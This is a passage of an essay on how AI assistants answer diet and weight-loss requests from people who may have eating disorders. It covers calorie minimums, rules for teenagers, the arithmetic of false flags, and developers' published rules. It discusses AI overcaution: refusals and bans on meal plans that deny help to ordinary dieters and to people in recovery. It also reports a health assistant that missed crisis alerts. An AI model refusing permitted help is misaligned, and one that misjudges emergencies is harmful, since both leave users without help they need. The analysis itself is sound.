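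Some people with diabetes need figures. Many who take insulin with meals match the dose to the carbohydrate in the food, and a wrong guess can make them seriously ill. An assistant could give them the grams of carbohydrate and leave out the calorie total. However, eating disorders are more common in people with type 1 diabetes than in their peers, so some users who need the numbers could also be harmed by them. A blanket rule to give or withhold figures doesn't suit these users, who need advice from a diabetes team that knows about both conditions.

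People recovering from anorexia can also need specific amounts. A dietitian may set portions to make sure a patient eats enough, and if an assistant says only "a moderate serving", someone who is afraid of food has to decide what moderate means.

An assistant can give figures freely but refuse to write a plan below a minimum energy level. This rule is easy to automate, and very few people would lose anything by it, since those who follow very low-energy diets on medical advice should be getting their plans from a clinic anyway. It also blocks requests for plans that would be dangerous for almost anyone. The small models in Pucci and colleagues' test usually accepted such requests if the user hadn't mentioned an eating disorder.

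A calorie minimum gives much less protection to someone who asks for an ordinary diet. According to Michigan Public (2023), Tessa gave Sharon Maxwell a daily limit that matched the standard reference intake on American food labels, and recommended a conventional rate of weight loss. No plausible minimum would have blocked that advice. A single minimum also can't suit everyone, because energy needs depend on age, activity and health, as the clinical psychologist Patrisia Nikolaou told Winecoff and Klyman. A minimum low enough for a small, inactive woman of 70 would allow a plan that was dangerous for a tall athlete of 19.

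The assistant would have to check the finished plan as well as the request. The assistants that Bilen and colleagues tested wrote plans with far fewer calories than the dietitian's, even though no prompt set a calorie limit. Stating the minimum could also backfire, because some users of calorie-tracking apps treat any official figure as a rule. Mia might make the minimum her new target.

The same approach could apply to weight. If losing 5 kilos would take Ruth below the healthy range, an assistant that knew her height and weight could point this out and decline to help. This check would miss anyone with atypical anorexia, because their weight would make the same goal look reasonable.

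### Stricter defaults for minors

The case for withholding a weight-loss plan is stronger if a 15-year-old sends the message, whatever the user's history. Eating disorders often begin at about that age, and the guidelines in Bilen and colleagues' study advise against weight loss for teenagers who are overweight but don't have obesity. Nandini Datta, a psychologist at Stanford, told Winecoff and Klyman that casual dieting in children and adolescents can quickly turn into extreme restriction. An assistant could suggest regular meals with the family and offer to help the user prepare for a doctor's appointment.

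This would disappoint many teenagers who would have come to no harm. It could also fail teenagers with obesity whose doctors have recommended a diet, and those with type 1 diabetes, who need carbohydrate figures as much as adults with the condition do. A rule against giving minors calorie deficits and target weights would avoid most of these problems if it still allowed carbohydrate counts and practical help with meals.

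The assistant first has to know the user's age. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) describes a system that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. If the system isn't confident, ChatGPT applies the teenage rules and lets adults prove their age to have them lifted. This inconveniences some adults but protects teenagers who lied about their age.

A stricter default for users under 18 still misses many people who develop eating disorders, because roughly three in ten eating disorders begin between 18 and 25. Mia is 22, so the default wouldn't cover her.

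### When most flags are wrong

The assistant has to decide who might be vulnerable unless it uses a question, warning or rule that applies to everybody. Suppose 10,000 people ask for a weight-loss plan and 500 of them (5%) are vulnerable. Suppose also that a detector catches 80% of the vulnerable users and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 400 | 100 | 500 |
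| Everyone else | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,350 | 8,650 | 10,000 |

Only 400 of the 1,350 flags, about 30%, are correct. The detector is fairly accurate, but it could wrongly flag 19 times as many people as it could correctly flag.

Whether that matters depends on what happens after a flag. Let b be the average benefit of the response to a vulnerable user and c its average cost to someone flagged by mistake. The response does more good than harm if:

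400 × b > 950 × c, or b > 2.4 × c

Suppose the assistant responds to a flag by leaving out calorie totals and asking one question. If Dana is flagged, she loses perhaps a minute. The response is then worthwhile if, on average, it helps a vulnerable user by more than about two and a half minutes of Dana's time is worth. It could meet that very low bar even if it only occasionally stopped someone from getting worse.

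If the assistant refuses instead, 950 people get no plan from it, including some who need to lose weight for medical reasons. For the benefits to match the harms, each refusal to a vulnerable user would have to do 2.4 times as much good as a mistaken refusal does harm. It might not do that much good, because Mia can get a plan elsewhere and may be less willing to mention her eating next time.

One argument for refusal is that b could be enormous, because anorexia kills people and going without a meal plan does not. But a mild response may prevent some of the same harm, so refusal is justified only if the additional harm it prevents outweighs its greater drawbacks. This can be the case when the flag is nearly certain to be right. If a user says that she has anorexia and wants to lose weight, the flag is very rarely wrong, so declining to write a weight-loss plan wrongly denies help to very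 few people.

The 30% depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Share who are vulnerable | Vulnerable users caught | Others wrongly flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 10% | 400 | 950 | 30% |
| 2% | 80% | 10% | 160 | 980 | 14% |
| 10% | 80% | 10% | 800 | 900 | 47% |
| 5% | 95% | 10% | 475 | 950 | 33% |
| 5% | 80% | 2% | 400 | 190 | 68% |

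The true share of vulnerable users may well be above 5%, because "vulnerable" includes people with a past eating disorder or a raised risk of one, and they have more reason than most to ask about dieting. In the table, catching more vulnerable users barely changes the share of flags that are correct, but reducing mistaken flags raises it a great deal. Nobody knows how often an assistant would wrongly flag an ordinary dieter.

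Asking the flagged users about their history would make a stronger response easier to justify. If half of the 400 vulnerable users disclosed a problem, and 2% of the other 950 gave an answer that suggested one, the question would identify 219 people, of whom 200, or 91%, were vulnerable. But the other 200 vulnerable users would make up about 18% of the people who denied having a problem, more than three times the vulnerable share of everyone who asked. If the assistant took "no" as proof of safety and restored the calorie target, it would lose most of the benefit of flagging users.

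The 100 vulnerable users the detector missed get the assistant's default answer. If a precaution has almost no downside, such as leaving out calorie figures the user didn't request, it is therefore better to take it with everyone.

A real detector may miss some of the people in most danger, whereas the example assumes that it is equally likely to catch every vulnerable user. Becker's Behavioral Health's *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases* reports a study of OpenAI's health product in which alerts for a suicide crisis line sometimes appeared in lower-risk scenarios but did not appear in some higher-risk ones. The product also underestimated the urgency of more than half of the scenarios that physicians considered emergencies.

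Even a small error rate also affects many people when an assistant has millions of users. OpenAI reported that about 40 million people a day were using ChatGPT Health within weeks of its release. If one in 100 of them asked for a diet, the detector in the example would wrongly flag 38,000 people a day.

### What developers say they do

Anthropic has published the most specific rule. It releases the main instructions it gives Claude in its own apps, and the software developer Simon Willison compares the versions. In 2025, Anthropic told Claude in general terms to avoid encouraging unhealthy approaches to eating or exercise. In April 2026, with Claude Opus 4.7, it added a passage on disordered eating, which Willison quotes. Once a user shows signs of disordered eating, Claude should give "no specific numbers, targets, or step-by-step plans" on diet or exercise anywhere else in the conversation,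 even if the figures would support healthier goals or illustrate a danger.

Under this option, Claude would leave out figures only for users who have given some sign of disordered eating. If Ruth mentioned her anorexia, Claude would not give her a calorie target even ten messages later, after the subject had changed. Dana would still get her numbers. Mia's message contains no sign of disordered eating, so the rule wouldn't affect Claude's reply to her unless she revealed more.

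The ban on step-by-step plans is harder to defend. Someone whose therapist has told her to eat six times a day might reasonably ask for help planning those meals. If Claude followed the rule literally, it could discuss regular eating with her but not write the plan. Anthropic may have decided that an assistant can't reliably tell a recovery plan from a restrictive one, but some people in recovery will still lose help they could have used.

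Other companies that build products on Claude write their own instructions, so the rule may not apply there. The published instructions for Anthropic's own apps are also incomplete. Willison found that those for Claude Fable 5.1 left out sections on particular features, such as memory and web search.

OpenAI's public statements say more about its safety systems than about how its models answer. *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) states that OpenAI's usage policies prohibit the promotion of eating disorders and that classifiers (programs that sort content into categories) check text, images and audio as people use its products. ChatGPT also sends conversations that show signs of acute distress to models that reason longer before answering. Mia's request doesn't promote an eating disorder or sound distressed, so neither measure would obviously affect it.

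In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI announced updates meant to detect risk that emerges gradually through subtle cues. These might help detect an eating disorder, which would show itself over weeks of questions about food. But OpenAI introduced the updates as help for people who are struggling or in distress, and they may miss dieters, who often sound pleased with themselves.

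OpenAI tells its models to take extra care with teenagers on body image and disordered eating, to offer them safer alternatives and to encourage them to seek support offline. It showed the rules to the American Psychological Association before publishing them. The details may have changed since, because ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' documents, recorded a reference to an August 2026 OpenAI article called *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*.

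OpenAI also offers developers a written policy on "harmful body ideals and behaviors" that they can use with a free classifier. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) warns that vague definitions lead to gaps in protection or overly broad filtering. The policy could help small app developers, who often have no eating disorder specialist to consult. But a classifier that judges each message by its content will also have difficulty recognizing when an ordinary-looking request comes from someone with an eating disorder.

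Google's published guidelines for its Gemini app have listed instructions for eating disorders, along with instructions for self-harm, as dangerous material that the app should not produce. This covers the openly dangerous requests that campaigners have tested, but it doesn't specify what Gemini should do when someone asks for a meal plan to lose 5 kilos.

All three companies have rules for users who reveal a problem or ask for something plainly harmful, and OpenAI has extra rules for teenagers. None of these rules clearly changes the first reply to Mia.

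### Clinical guidance and regulation

Clinical guidelines generally favour asking before advising, at least for strict diets. NICE, which writes clinical guidance for England, told clinicians in its 2014 obesity guideline to assess people for eating disorders before starting them on a very low-calorie diet. In its guideline on eating disorders, NICE also tells clinicians not to rely on a screening questionnaire such as SCOFF alone to decide whether someone has an eating disorder. An assistant that asked Mia five yes-or-no questions and accepted her answers would fall short of that standard. A clinician can also weigh her, speak to her family or see her again in a fortnight.

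The guidance is less settled for ordinary weight-loss advice. Jebeile and colleagues recommend screening and Tsompanaki and colleagues consider it unnecessary, but both groups were writing about staffed programmes. For teenagers, the American Academy of Pediatrics advised doctors in 2016 to discourage dieting and meal skipping, and to talk about healthy habits and family meals instead of weight. An assistant could follow that advice with every teenage user without screening anyone.

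Purpose-built chatbots can do more because they are connected to a clinic. Patients who used ED ESSI agreed at the start that the chatbot could assess their risk. Sharp explains that if it detected a medical or psychiatric danger, it stopped the conversation, urged the patient to seek immediate care and alerted the treating team. If a general-purpose assistant ended a conversation in the same way, the user would usually have nobody to help them.

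Regulators have concentrated on products that companies present as medical. The US Food and Drug Administration generally leaves low-risk software alone if its maker promotes it for healthy eating or weight loss. The same software would normally count as a medical device if its maker promoted it as a treatment for anorexia. Dana, Ruth and Mia are using a product that nobody has promoted as a treatment.

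Linardon calls this a "regulatory blind spot" because assistants can influence how people interpret their symptoms and whether they seek help, but don't have to meet the standards for dedicated mental health tools. In a survey that Sharp discusses, 18% of 155 community participants had used AI tools, most often ChatGPT, to learn about or manage eating disorder symptoms.

Online safety laws cover some of the most dangerous material. Britain's Online Safety Act requires the services it covers to keep children from seeing content that promotes eating disorders or gives instructions for them. Pucci and colleagues cite the Act as part of a wider effort to protect children. As passed in 2023, it was aimed mainly at search engines and sites where users see each other's posts, so it does not clearly cover an assistant's private replies. Even if it covered every assistant, a moderate meal plan would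 not count as promoting an eating disorder, and Mia is too old for the Act's child protections.
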